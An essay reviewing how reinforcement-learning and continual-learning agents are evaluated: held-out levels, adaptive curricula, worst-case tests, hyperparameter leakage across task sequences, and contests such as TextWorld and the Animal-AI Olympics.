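Each training run took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so it was impractical to repeat the full experiment for every new method. Procgen's designers recommended 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier mode. Agents begin to generalise at roughly this point, which leaves room for a better method to show an improvement. Researchers still follow this convention. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on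 the first 200 levels of each game and tests on later levels.

Before these benchmarks, researchers usually tested agents on the game they had trained on. Many added randomness, such as starting the agent in a random position or sometimes making it repeat its last action. This was meant to catch programs like Brute, which searched for good sequences of actions without looking at the screen and beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. In the maze experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that such randomness doesn't reliably detect memorisation. An agent can memorise a maze well enough to cope with a different starting point.

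Scores on new levels can also mislead if they aren't compared with random play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with one that pressed buttons at random. In the game Heist, agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.9 on new levels, while random play scored 3.2. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.9, well above random play, but didn't improve their score on new ones. So everything these agents had learned was specific to the training levels.

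In Miner, the agents' scores depended on how the evaluator selected actions from the probabilities the agents assigned to them. When Keshari drew actions at random according to those probabilities, the agents scored 5.9 on new levels, five times the score of random play. When Keshari always took the most probable action, they scored 0.6, about half the score of random play. Nine of the twelve published codebases that Keshari checked didn't explicitly specify which rule to use. The problem is probably smaller in most published results, because these agents trained for 8 million steps, only a third of the recommended amount, and the two rules usually give the same action once an agent strongly prefers one.

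### From levels to curricula

These experiments change the levels and keep the game fixed. They don't vary the order of the levels systematically either, since each episode begins with a level drawn at random. The agents stop learning before the test, so their scores reflect what they learned in training, whereas an evaluation curriculum is supposed to measure how well an agent learns new tasks.

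The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a score on the training material can mislead, even with a thousand examples, but weak evidence about how many curricula an agent needs. Curricula can differ in more ways than CoinRun levels, which suggests that an agent needs more of them, but each curriculum contains many tasks, so the agent may need fewer.

One Procgen experiment comes closer to a curriculum. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. An agent moved on when it completed a level, as in GoodAI's contest, but any failure sent it back to the first level. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but their performance on random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

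The agents may have overfit because they trained on too few levels, rather than because the order was fixed. They rarely got past the twentieth level and practised mostly on the early ones. Agents that train on 100 levels in random order also overfit badly. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training another agent on the same twenty levels in random order.

Other evaluators have held out whole games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 contest that used the sixteen public Procgen games and four new ones. The new games gave some protection against training methods that suited only the public ones.

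In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made a similar split for language models, with far more tasks. They wrote 400 programs, each generating one kind of problem, such as Sudoku or sorting a list, and checking the answers. They set aside 50 kinds for testing and trained models on up to 256 of the others. Scores on the 50 unseen kinds consistently improved as the number of training kinds grew. This is better evidence about curricula than CoinRun, because the test problems had new rules too. But the training program picked the kinds of problem at random, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of their order.

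### When an algorithm picks the next level

Zeng and colleagues' programs also adjust the difficulty. Each kind of problem starts at its easiest setting, and the programs add a harder one once the model gets at least 90% right at the hardest setting so far. This adaptive curriculum keeps the model from wasting time on problems it always solves or never solves.

But each time the model masters a setting, it gets harder problems and its training accuracy falls, although it is better than before.

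More formally, let V(θ) be the agent's average score on level θ, and let P̄(θ) be the probability of that level in the target distribution. The evaluator wants to know

Σ P̄(θ)V(θ),

but the training score is Σ P(θ)V(θ), where P is whatever mix of levels the curriculum is using at the time. Suppose half of all levels are easy and half are hard. An agent solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, so its true average is 60%. If the curriculum picks hard levels 80% of the time, its training score is 42%. Later the agent improves to 95% and 40%, a true average of 67.5%, but by then the curriculum picks only hard levels, so the training score falls to 40%.

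The regular tests that the Syllabus documentation recommends avoid this problem, but they can be biased in another way. If an evaluator runs many episodes in parallel and averages the first ten to finish, short episodes are overrepresented, and *Evaluation* notes that these probably earned lower scores.

In reinforcement learning, the simple alternative to an adaptive curriculum is *domain randomisation*, which draws every training level at random. *Prioritised level replay* instead stores useful levels, often those where the agent predicted its own reward least accurately, and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small edits to the stored ones.

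Many of these methods aim for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the methods approximate regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that two common approximations were poor guides to what an agent could still learn in a robot navigation simulator, so the agent spent much of its time on levels it had already mastered. They proposed choosing levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is highest for levels the agent solves half the time, and zero for levels it always or never solves.

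### The icy road

An adaptive curriculum can also teach the wrong behaviour. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator. Ice is rare on real roads and hard to see. A curriculum that concentrates on difficult conditions would include a lot of ice, so the car might learn to drive slowly even in good weather.

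The shift does harm only because the car can't detect the ice. If it could, it would slow down on icy roads and drive normally on others, and the extra practice would do no harm.

In one of the paper's experiments, an agent has to eat either an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. A correct apple is worth 3, a correct banana 10, and the apple is correct 70% of the time. On average, the apple is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and the banana 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent should eat the banana. But if the curriculum makes the apple correct more than 10/13 of the time (about 77%), the apple becomes the better choice in training.

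Jiang and colleagues also tried a racing game in which, on average, one in sixteen stretches of track had invisible ice. Unlike in the example, the agent encountered less ice with prioritised level replay than with random sampling. They think this is because tracks without ice allow higher scores, which made the estimated regret higher there.

With a realistic amount of ice on the test tracks, these agents scored 543, compared with 581 for agents trained on random levels. That difference of 38 has a standard error of about 31, so it could easily be due to chance. But agents trained with the same kind of curriculum and a realistic amount of ice scored 618. That is 75 more than the agents that scored 543, with a standard error of about 22, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

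Fixing the amount of ice in this way gives up the extra practice on icy roads. Jiang and colleagues' own method, SAMPLR, keeps that practice by letting the curriculum choose icy tracks. At each step, a second simulator redraws the hidden ice with the true probabilities, given what the agent has observed so far, and the agent learns from the outcome in that simulator. The SAMPLR agent scored 616 with a realistic amount of ice. With ice on 40% of the track, it scored 195, while agents trained with a fixed, realistic amount scored 75. The method requires knowing the true distribution.

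### Recognising the training levels

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, connect the choice of training levels to the generalisation gap. Their idea is that an agent overfits by recognising which training level it is in and then using a policy for that level. They state the bound

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / |L|),

where |L| is the number of training levels, D is a constant such that scores stay between −D/2 and D/2, and I measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which level it is in. If it behaves as if it can't tell the levels apart, I is zero and so is the bound.

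Taken literally, the bound is too strong. Knowing which of |L| levels an agent is in gives at most ln |L| nats of information. With 8,000 levels, and success scored as 1 and failure as 0 (so D = 2), the gap could never exceed about 9.5 percentage points, but in RandomMazes it was 15. The theorem probably requires I to measure information about the whole training set, which can be much more than ln |L|.

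With 200 training levels in each Procgen game, a simple classifier could identify the current level from the agent's internal state 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. With prioritised level replay, accuracy fell to 35%. Across games and methods, agents whose internal state contained more information about the level tended to have larger generalisation gaps, with a correlation of 0.6.

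Garcin and colleagues also tried choosing the levels that were hardest to recognise, which produced the smallest gap of any strategy but the worst scores on new levels. In Miner, prioritised level replay reduced the gap only because scores on the training levels fell. They therefore propose a second measure, the *shift gap*, which is the agent's score on the curriculum's own mix of levels minus its average score when all training levels count equally. A large shift gap is a sign that the agent has adapted to the curriculum's mix.

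DRED learns a generator from a sample of levels and trains the agent on both the sample and the generated levels. The test environment was a grid world where moss tends to lie near the goal and lava far from it. Older curriculum methods drew on any level the simulator could produce, including levels that broke this pattern, and their agents did badly on both training and new levels. DRED started from 512 levels and scored 1.2 times as high as the next best method on 2,048 new ones. It also solved twice as many of a set of rare layouts.

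GoodAI's advice to design extra tasks was similar, but its contestants had one curriculum to work from, not 512 levels.

### Random levels, hand-made levels and worst cases

Researchers still disagree about how to test such agents. Testing on random levels from the target distribution gives an unbiased estimate of an agent's average score, but that average can hide rare, serious failures. Someone also has to choose the distribution, and sampling uniformly from everything a simulator can produce may give too much weight to levels that would never matter in practice, such as those without the moss pattern.

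Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared fourteen training methods on five simulated four-legged robots in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*. With three of the robots, no method succeeded more than 5% of the time on random terrain at full difficulty, which left little room to tell the methods apart. So they used a set with a quarter of the difficulty as their main test.

Domain randomisation trained robots on exactly the full-difficulty distribution, but it was never among the best methods, even when the test used that distribution. A simple curriculum that promoted robots to harder terrain as they improved was among the best on four of the five robots. GoodAI wanted the training and evaluation curricula to come from the same distribution. That is right for the evaluation curriculum, but an agent may learn more from a different training distribution, at least when training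 time is limited.

Hand-made levels let the evaluator test agents on situations that matter to people and that a generator might rarely produce. Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary, so performance on them isn't representative. Designers can also tune their methods to a small, familiar set of levels.

Still, structured tests sometimes show differences that random ones miss. Gilewicz and colleagues built seven families of terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method had trained on. On three robots, the method that scored best on the easier random levels was not the best on the structured terrain. Choosing a method by its score on the random levels would have lowered success on the structured terrain by 5.4 points with one robot and 5.7 with another. The 2.4-point loss with the third was within the noise.

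Rutherford and colleagues prefer a worst-case test. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the levels where it did worst, such as the bottom 1%. They then rerun the agent on those levels and report the new average. In their navigation simulator, all the methods had similar averages over the full set, but training on levels with a high p(1 − p) gave clearly better results on the worst levels.

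The second run is essential because some levels will look hard by chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every level and gets four attempts at each. On average, it will fail all four attempts on 1 level in 16 and succeed only once on 1 level in 4. The worst quarter of levels will appear to have a success rate of 19%, even though all the levels are equally hard. Gilewicz and colleagues use this example to explain why they choose the worst levels from one set of attempts and score them on another.

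Worst-case scores have drawbacks too. Each method has its own worst levels, so two methods may be scored on different ones. The evaluator also has to exclude impossible levels, which is easy in a maze but hard in many other settings. And worst-case scores don't measure how well the agent does on all other levels, which may matter more when failures do little harm.

A worst-case test doesn't always change the result, either. On four of the five robots, the methods that did best on the hardest quarter of the easier random levels were all among the best on average. But *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) found that in Minigrid, a set of simple mazes where regret can be calculated exactly, training on true regret was far better than any other method on the worst solvable levels. The usefulness of a worst-case test seems to depend on the setting, so it makes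 sense to report its result alongside the average.

### Training, validation and test games

With any of these tests, designers could still tune their agents to the test set. The usual solution is a three-way split. The agent learns from the training set, the designer uses a validation set to choose between versions, and the evaluator uses the test set only for the final score.

Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems, the competition* describes a 2019 contest with such a split. Agents played text games in which they typed commands such as "pick up key" to find a recipe in a house, gather the ingredients and cook the meal. A generator produced different houses and recipes. Contestants had 4,440 games for training and could submit agents for scoring on 222 hidden validation games. The organisers then ran each contestant's best-scoring agent from validation on 514 hidden test games,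 some with foods that had not appeared in training.

The winning agent, by Pedro Lima, earned 91.9% of the available points on the test games, or 70.8% after a penalty for using extra information from the game. The unpenalised score is good evidence that the agent could handle new games from this generator. But Microsoft Research concluded that the agent had limited ability to plan and had probably found a simple strategy that worked across the games. It blamed the games for allowing such a strategy.

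## Continual learning: tuning on one task sequence and testing on another

In the TextWorld contest, designers used one set of games to choose between versions of their agents, and the organisers scored the agents on another set. Researchers in continual learning rarely split task sequences this way. They hold out test images, but usually choose a method's settings on the same task sequence that they score it on.

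A typical experiment splits a photo dataset with 100 classes into ten tasks of ten classes each. A neural network learns the tasks one after another and must then tell all 100 classes apart. It can't go back to earlier tasks, though many methods let it keep a few old examples. Every method has to balance remembering old classes against learning new ones, and that balance depends heavily on the method's settings.

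### How the sequence leaks through the designer

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, describe the usual protocol:

1. The researcher splits each task's images into training, validation and test images.
2. A network trains on the whole sequence with one choice of settings, and the researcher measures its accuracy on the validation images.
3. The researcher repeats this with many other settings and keeps the best.
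4. The accuracy of the winning settings on the test images becomes the method's published score.

*Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) reports that many studies skip the validation images and choose the settings directly on the test images. Its examples include the papers that introduced DER, FOSTER and EASE, three methods it also tests.

Separate test images prevent a network from scoring well by memorising photographs, but they don't prevent the designer from fitting the settings to the sequence. Many methods have a setting for how strongly to resist changes to what the network already knows. The best strength depends partly on how much the tasks in the sequence have in common. A designer who runs the whole sequence thirty times with different strengths can find the one that suits it. The resulting advantage will carry over to new photographs of the same classes,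 because it comes from the classes and their order.

Suppose a designer tries thirty settings that have the same average accuracy across the curriculum distribution. On any one sequence, each setting's accuracy differs from that average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the thirty on that sequence will typically score about 6 points above its average. This gain remains on new test images from the same sequence but disappears on a new sequence. Trying only five settings would typically gain about 3.5 points, so the protocol also favours designers who try more settings.

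Tuning and testing on the same task sequence is environment overfitting, as Whiteson and colleagues defined it. Training follows the rules, with every task presented in the right order, but the designer already knows how the whole sequence turns out.

Another objection, raised by both Chaudhry and colleagues and Cha and Cho, is that nobody could follow the usual protocol in real use, even if it gave accurate scores. A household robot that learns for a year can't repeat the same year thirty times so that its designer can pick the best settings.

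### A-GEM: three tasks for tuning, seventeen for the score

Chaudhry and colleagues proposed reserving some of the tasks for choosing settings. In their experiments with twenty tasks, they used the first three for this and could repeat them as often as necessary. They then reset the network and trained it on the other seventeen, showing it each example only once, and reported scores for those seventeen.

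They assume that all the tasks come from the same distribution, and their experiments largely guarantee it. In one, every task rearranges the pixels of handwritten digits in a new random way. In another, they randomly divided 100 classes of photographs into twenty groups of five. The distribution here follows from how the researchers made the tasks, whereas GoodAI never specified its distribution.

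The separation between tuning and scored tasks is not always complete. For one set of animal photographs, the five classes in each task were drawn from the same fifty, and classes could recur across tasks. A class in a scored task therefore has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of having appeared in at least one of the three tuning tasks.

A bigger problem is that the tuning sequence is much shorter than the evaluation sequence. The network has only two earlier tasks to remember by the end of the three tuning tasks, but sixteen by the end of the seventeen evaluation tasks. Settings that protect old knowledge well enough during tuning may therefore allow too much forgetting during evaluation.

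The results don't show how much the usual protocol had inflated scores, because Chaudhry and colleagues both tuned on a separate task sequence and limited training to a single pass through the data. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, barely beat plain training under the new protocol. In the appendix, they attribute this to the single pass, since the method needs several passes and a large network to work well.

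*Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) used the same split, but Cha and Cho report that researchers applied such protocols to only a few older methods and that the usual protocol remained dominant.

### Cha and Cho's two phases

Cha and Cho tune methods on one dataset and evaluate them on another that shares no classes with the first. For each method, they try 30 random combinations of settings, each on five random class orders, for a total of 150 training runs. They then use the best combination unchanged on the evaluation dataset, again with five class orders. The study took more than 8,000 experiments.

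In one comparison, they randomly chose two separate sets of 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They tuned on one set and scored on the other, using ten tasks of ten classes each. The table shows *final accuracy*, measured after the last task, and *average accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies after each task. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Final: tuning classes | Final: new classes | Average: tuning classes | Average: new classes |
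|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER (2021) | 63.3 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| FOSTER (2022) | 58.4 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 68.4 |
| MEMO (2022) | 57.9 | 61.9 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| WA (2020) | 54.7 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| PODNet (2020) | 55.4 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| BiC (2019) | 54.2 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 71.8 |

On the new classes, DER's final accuracy was more than 8 points higher than FOSTER's and MEMO's, although the papers introducing those two methods had reported small gains over DER. The paper introducing BEEF, another recent method, had also reported a small gain, but BEEF has no result here because its training failed on some class orders.

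Cha and Cho also describe the recent methods as significantly worse than WA, PODNet and BiC, which overstates the difference. In average accuracy, FOSTER fell behind all three, but MEMO trailed PODNet and BiC by less than half a point, which is well within the noise. In final accuracy, FOSTER and MEMO beat all three older methods.

The case for DER is stronger. It had the highest final accuracy in nine of the ten evaluations of this kind, although these used only three evaluation datasets. The exception was a six-task sequence from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, with settings chosen on ImageNet, where FOSTER scored 65.3% and DER 64.8%. BEEF nearly matched DER on a six-task ImageNet sequence, with 75.1% to DER's 75.8%. But DER achieves its accuracy with a network that grows with every task and would eventually become too large to be practical.

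### How much of the drop is leakage?

Most scores in the table are higher on the new classes than on the tuning classes, probably because the new classes are easier. The generalisation gap is therefore negative for most methods and is a poor measure of overfitting. The differences between methods are more useful. DER's lead over FOSTER in final accuracy grew from 5.0 points on the tuning classes to 8.8 on the new ones, and its lead in average accuracy grew from 0.9 to 8.7.

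So the change of classes does seem to have hurt FOSTER more than DER. But DER was already ahead on the tuning classes, where every method was tested on the same sequence it was tuned on. Something other than the new classes must explain that part of its lead.

One possible explanation is that thirty random combinations cover much less of the search space for some methods than for others. Cha and Cho tuned eight settings for DER and thirteen for FOSTER, which gave FOSTER about 2,000 times as many possible combinations. The search improved on DER's published settings, raising final accuracy on the tuning classes from 62.0% to 63.3%. For FOSTER, it raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 72.0% but lowered final accuracy from 60.7% to 58.4%. Cha and Cho selected settings by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, and FOSTER's published settings scored slightly higher on this measure than the ones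 they selected, at 65.0 to 64.5.

The evaluation therefore used settings for FOSTER that were not the best available. Running its published settings on the new classes too would have shown how much this mattered. Still, a method that needs a long search is less useful to anyone who can't run one.

Cha and Cho's experiments with pretrained networks, which have already learned from a large image collection, separate the causes better. EASE was the most recent method tested, and Ranpac was an older one. With their published settings, the two were about equal on a dataset of 200 bird species (77.1% for EASE and 78.3% for Ranpac). The next table shows their final accuracy on ten tasks from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. Cha and Cho chose the settings either on the bird dataset or on other classes from ImageNet-R.

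| Method | Settings chosen on birds | Settings chosen on other ImageNet-R classes |
|---|---|---|
| EASE | 63.4 | 78.3 |
| Ranpac | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Adam-Adapter | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Both columns use the same evaluation classes, so the difference in EASE's scores comes almost entirely from the settings. Tuning on the wrong kind of images lowered EASE's score by 15 points but barely lowered the scores of the other two methods. EASE can do nearly as well as Ranpac, but only if its designer already has a good idea of what the images will look like. This weakness doesn't show up under the usual protocol, which always tunes on images that match the evaluation images.

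Ranpac had the highest final accuracy in 15 of the 20 evaluations with pretrained networks. In the other five, its results varied widely with the class order. On twenty tasks from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, it averaged 38.5% with a standard deviation of 31.1 points, while EASE scored 54.0%. Scores of 64% on three of the five orders and almost zero on the other two would give roughly Ranpac's mean and deviation, so testing only one order would probably have made the method look either excellent or useless.

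### Same shape, different content

Cha and Cho's phases use different classes and class orders, but they always have the same number of tasks and the same number of classes per task. A designer who tunes on ten equally sized tasks therefore knows that the evaluation will also have ten equally sized tasks.

The shape of the task sequence matters a great deal in Cha and Cho's results. Besides sequences of ten equal tasks, they used six-task sequences in which the first task contains half of all the classes. On the new ImageNet classes, BiC and PODNet were nearly equal with ten tasks, at 58.8% and 57.5%. With six tasks, BiC scored 38.4% and PODNet 65.5%, even though Cha and Cho had tuned each method separately for that shape. Settings tuned on a different shape might have made the difference larger.

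They acknowledge this limitation, but argue that some features of real applications are predictable and that a completely unpredictable test would be too harsh. This is reasonable if the user knows how many tasks to expect. A company that adds ten products to its catalogue every month might know this, but the owner of a household robot wouldn't. For the robot, the curriculum distribution should include sequences of different lengths, and the evaluator should draw the shape at random too. An easy first step would be to choose settings on the ten-task sequences and score them on the six-task ones, and vice versa.

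### DARPA's programme: curricula as code

Cha and Cho worked with image classifiers. Agents that learn by acting are harder to compare, because two experiments can use the same games but differ in their order and the amount of practice. DARPA, the US military's research agency, faced this problem in its Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which began in 2018. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme evaluated five teams. Each team worked in a different simulated environment, with one each for a household robot, drones, road vehicles, open-world exploration and the strategy game StarCraft 2.

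*Continual Reinforcement Learning with TELLA* (Fendley, Costello and colleagues, 2022) describes software that the programme used to make such experiments repeatable. A TELLA curriculum is Python code that anyone can share and run. It lists a series of blocks, the tasks in each block, and the variants of each task, such as driving on an icy road at dusk. It also limits how many steps or episodes an agent can spend on each variant, so every agent gets the same amount of practice.

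A block is either a *learning block*, in which the agent receives rewards and can improve, or an *evaluation block*, in which TELLA hides the rewards and records how well the agent performs. A researcher can put the same evaluation block after every learning block to see what the agent has gained or forgotten. For example, if an agent scores 80 on task A before learning task B and 60 afterwards, its *backward transfer* from B to A is 60/80 = 0.75. A value below 1 means that learning B has made the agent worse at A.

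An evaluation block measures what the agent can do at one point in a curriculum, usually on tasks from that same curriculum, so it differs from an evaluation curriculum. If the designer has already tuned the agent on the whole curriculum, hiding the rewards during evaluation doesn't remove the advantage gained from that tuning.

In TELLA, a *lifetime* is one run of an agent through a curriculum. The user decides how many lifetimes to run, and TELLA gives each one new random seeds. Baker and colleagues recommended running enough lifetimes for statistically reliable results, rather than a fixed number for every experiment. TELLA can also shuffle the task variants within a block, and it records the seed so that others can reproduce the order. Without shuffling, all the lifetimes follow the same curriculum.

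The DARPA evaluations varied the task order between runs. Baker and colleagues describe two main types of curriculum, one that gives the agent all its practice on a task in a single long block and another that spreads the same practice over several shorter blocks in shuffled order. Unlike Cha and Cho's protocol, the evaluations therefore also varied how often the agent switched between tasks.

However, the team led by the University of Pennsylvania ran its image-classification experiments on a fixed curriculum. Of the two versions of its system that it compared, one learned about twice as efficiently as the other, with scores of 3.4 and 1.6 relative to a network trained on a single task. But it also forgot more, losing an average of 20.8 points on earlier tasks, compared with 0.4 for the other version. The standard deviation of the larger loss was 15.2 points, which does not include variation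 between curricula because the curriculum never changed.

The programme's goal was to find each system's strengths and weaknesses, not to pick a winner, so a fixed curriculum was not necessarily a mistake. In *L2Explorer*, Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) defend designed curricula over completely random ones. L2Explorer is a 3D world that the programme's researchers can reconfigure by changing the objects, lighting or rewards. Johnson and colleagues want each curriculum to test a particular hypothesis, such as whether an agent can cope with a change in rewards. The designer fixes some features and lets others vary at random.

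A designed curriculum is better for finding out why an agent fails. If only the colour of the targets changes and the agent's score collapses, the colour change is almost certainly the cause, whereas two random worlds might differ in many ways. But like hand-made game levels, designed curricula don't give an estimate of average performance.

Johnson and colleagues' framework also allows designers to choose settings before the scored curriculum begins, but this is a safeguard only if they use other curricula to make those choices. Shuffling the order of known tasks, as in the DARPA evaluations, hides the order from designers, who still know which tasks will appear.

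### Tuning on the start of a lifetime

Another way to limit the designer's knowledge is to cut tuning short. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent's designer to an engineer at a water-treatment plant, who might have a few days to try out a controller before it has to run for years. In their protocol, the designer tests each choice of settings for only the first k percent of the agent's lifetime, then runs the agent for a full lifetime with the settings that performed best.

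Mesbahi and colleagues tested the DQN algorithm in a game where the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects. Every 10,000 steps, the game swaps two of the numbers the agent sees. With a lifetime of 10 million steps and k = 1, the tuning period includes about ten swaps and the whole lifetime about a thousand. The chosen settings worked well at first, but performance collapsed after the tuning period. The researchers tried three ways of picking the best settings, and none prevented the collapse.

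The same thing happened in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, although nothing in that task ever changes. The agent failed because its settings were right for a short lifetime but not for a long one.

The learning rates help explain why. In the catching game, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. A high rate helps an agent learn quickly, which is all a short trial measures, but can make learning unstable later. Short trials also tended to favour less exploration. As Mesbahi and colleagues raised k from 1 to 100, performance over the full lifetime generally improved.

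Several modified versions of DQN did much better than the original when their settings were also chosen from only 1% of the lifetime, so this restriction alone does not explain DQN's poor results. Most of the modifications aim to preserve the network's ability to learn. In the catching game, for example, penalising large changes from the network's initial weights largely prevented the collapse.

No single modification worked in every environment. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, consistently did well on the pole-balancing task. In Jelly Bean World, a larger environment where the values of some items keep switching, it did partly worse than plain DQN, even with 20% of the lifetime for tuning. The most effective modification there was the penalty on changes from the initial weights. But that penalty made a different algorithm, SAC, perform even worse when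 a simulated four-legged robot had to switch from walking to running. Someone who tested these modifications in only one environment could easily have recommended one that does poorly in others.

K-percent evaluation tests whether settings still work over a lifetime much longer than the tuning period, which Cha and Cho do not test, but it stays in the same environment. The early part of a lifetime is also not a random sample of the whole, so a poor score could mean either that the settings fit the early part too closely or that the later part is harder. Repeated tests would also leak information about the rest of the lifetime into tuning.

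### One persistent world with held-out seeds

All these protocols assume that the evaluator gives the agent a series of tasks. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, argue that this makes the problem too easy. They agree that tuning over whole lifetimes leaks information. They also object to telling the agent when one task ends and another begins, because the agent then knows when to store what it has learned, and to resetting the world between attempts, because this undoes the agent's mistakes and replaces whatever it has used up.

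They propose a single persistent world instead. The agent moves around a grid and eats beans to maintain its food and water levels. The beans come in four flavours, and the colour of each flavour varies by region. Eaten beans don't grow back, so the agent eventually has to travel to places where a familiar flavour may have an unfamiliar colour. Some beans also have delayed effects. A salty bean provides 10 units of food but removes 10 units of water ten steps later, so a sensible agent finds a water-giving bean before eating a salty one. The order in which the agent encounters these problems depends on where it goes rather than on a schedule.

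A random seed determines each world. Meinert and colleagues treat every seed as a separate lifetime, which begins with a fresh copy of the agent. Evaluators should publish the generator and the lifetime length in advance, keep the evaluation seeds hidden during development, and release them with the results. Each hidden seed is then an independent draw from the curriculum distribution that the generator defines. GoodAI wanted such draws in 2017 but had no generator to make them.

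This safeguard comes from the hidden seeds, not from the persistent world. If a designer tuned and scored an agent on the same seed, the design could overfit to that world, just as it could to a sequence of tasks. Task-based evaluations can have the same safeguard if evaluators draw fresh task sequences for testing. The case for a persistent world therefore depends on whether task boundaries and resets give the agent unrealistic help, which varies with the application. A factory robot may well be told when its task changes, such as when it starts on a new product, but a robot exploring another planet won't be.

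A persistent world also makes comparisons harder. Two agents with the same seed start in the same place but may then have completely different experiences. An agent that never leaves its first region won't face any unfamiliar colours, so its score is little evidence of how it handles them. GoodAI had a similar problem with agents that never got past the first task. Meinert and colleagues accept that fixed sequences are better for controlled comparisons of forgetting and transfer. For their own world, they recommend reporting many separate measurements, such as how quickly an agent recovers from its first shortage, instead of a single score.

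So far, Meinert and colleagues have only proposed the protocol. They haven't tested any agents under it or worked out how long a lifetime should be.

They also note that hidden seeds "cannot erase an agent's development history". Every world has the same four flavours and the same rules, so a designer could train an agent in thousands of generated worlds and then test it for a single lifetime in a hidden one. The agent would never have seen that world but might have little left to learn. They suspect that a large enough agent based on a language model could already solve the benchmark, perhaps without learning anything lasting during the test.

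Preparation of this kind can also be legitimate. An agent that has learned in other worlds that colours change while flavours stay the same has generalised in the way the benchmark is meant to reward. The score can't distinguish this from tuning to the benchmark, so Meinert and colleagues want developers to disclose their training data, their practice in the simulator, how much tuning they did, and whether the agent's parameters or memory changed during the scored lifetime.

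## The Animal-AI Olympics and the ARC Prize: tests hidden from contestants

Contest organisers can make this sort of preparation harder by telling contestants very little about the test. In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, contestants received a simulated arena and some objects to put in it, but no test tasks, so they had to design their own training curricula. The ARC Prize, an annual contest that began in 2024, publishes some of its tasks but hides the ones used for scoring.

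### An arena and some building blocks

Researchers who study animal intelligence often put food where an animal can get it only by using a particular ability, such as remembering where an object went. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) turned such experiments into computer tests. The agent sees a small 3D arena, can move and turn, and earns rewards for reaching food. To train their agents, contestants could arrange walls, ramps, boxes and other objects in the arena however they liked. Sixty teams did this over four months.

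*Challenge Accepted* (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019) explains that the organisers wanted to compare AI with animals directly, and since animals don't know the tasks in advance, the contestants shouldn't either.

According to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* (GoodAI supported the contest), contestants knew only the names and brief descriptions of ten categories:

- food: finding and reaching it
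- preferences: choosing the better of two options
- obstacles: getting past barriers
- avoidance: staying away from harmful things
- spatial reasoning: working out where food must be
- generalisation: coping with new colours or unexpected objects
- internal models: carrying on when the lights go out
- object permanence: remembering food that has gone out of sight
- numerosity: telling larger amounts from smaller ones
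- causal reasoning: using objects to get at food

During the contest, teams could test their agents on 300 representative problems, but they saw only a score for each category. A team might learn that its agent was bad at object permanence without finding out what the problems looked like. The full test had 900 problems, with three slightly different versions of each of 300 tasks. Since both sets were based on 300 items, the problems available during the contest seem to have been one version of each task. If so, teams were choosing between agents using problems very similar to those in the final test, though they couldn't train on them.

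### How the agents did

Crosby and colleagues report results for twelve types of task instead of the original ten categories. They compare the agents with a simple hand-written rule that steers towards the colours of food and away from the colours of harmful objects. The averages in the table cover only the agents that beat this rule overall, and the best scores in different rows may come from different agents.

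| Type of task | Problems | Simple rule (%) | Average agent (%) | Best agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-shaped mazes | 69 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 45 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Mazes with several arms | 54 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
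| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | 90 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Changed colours and surprises | 90 | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Lights going out | 90 | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

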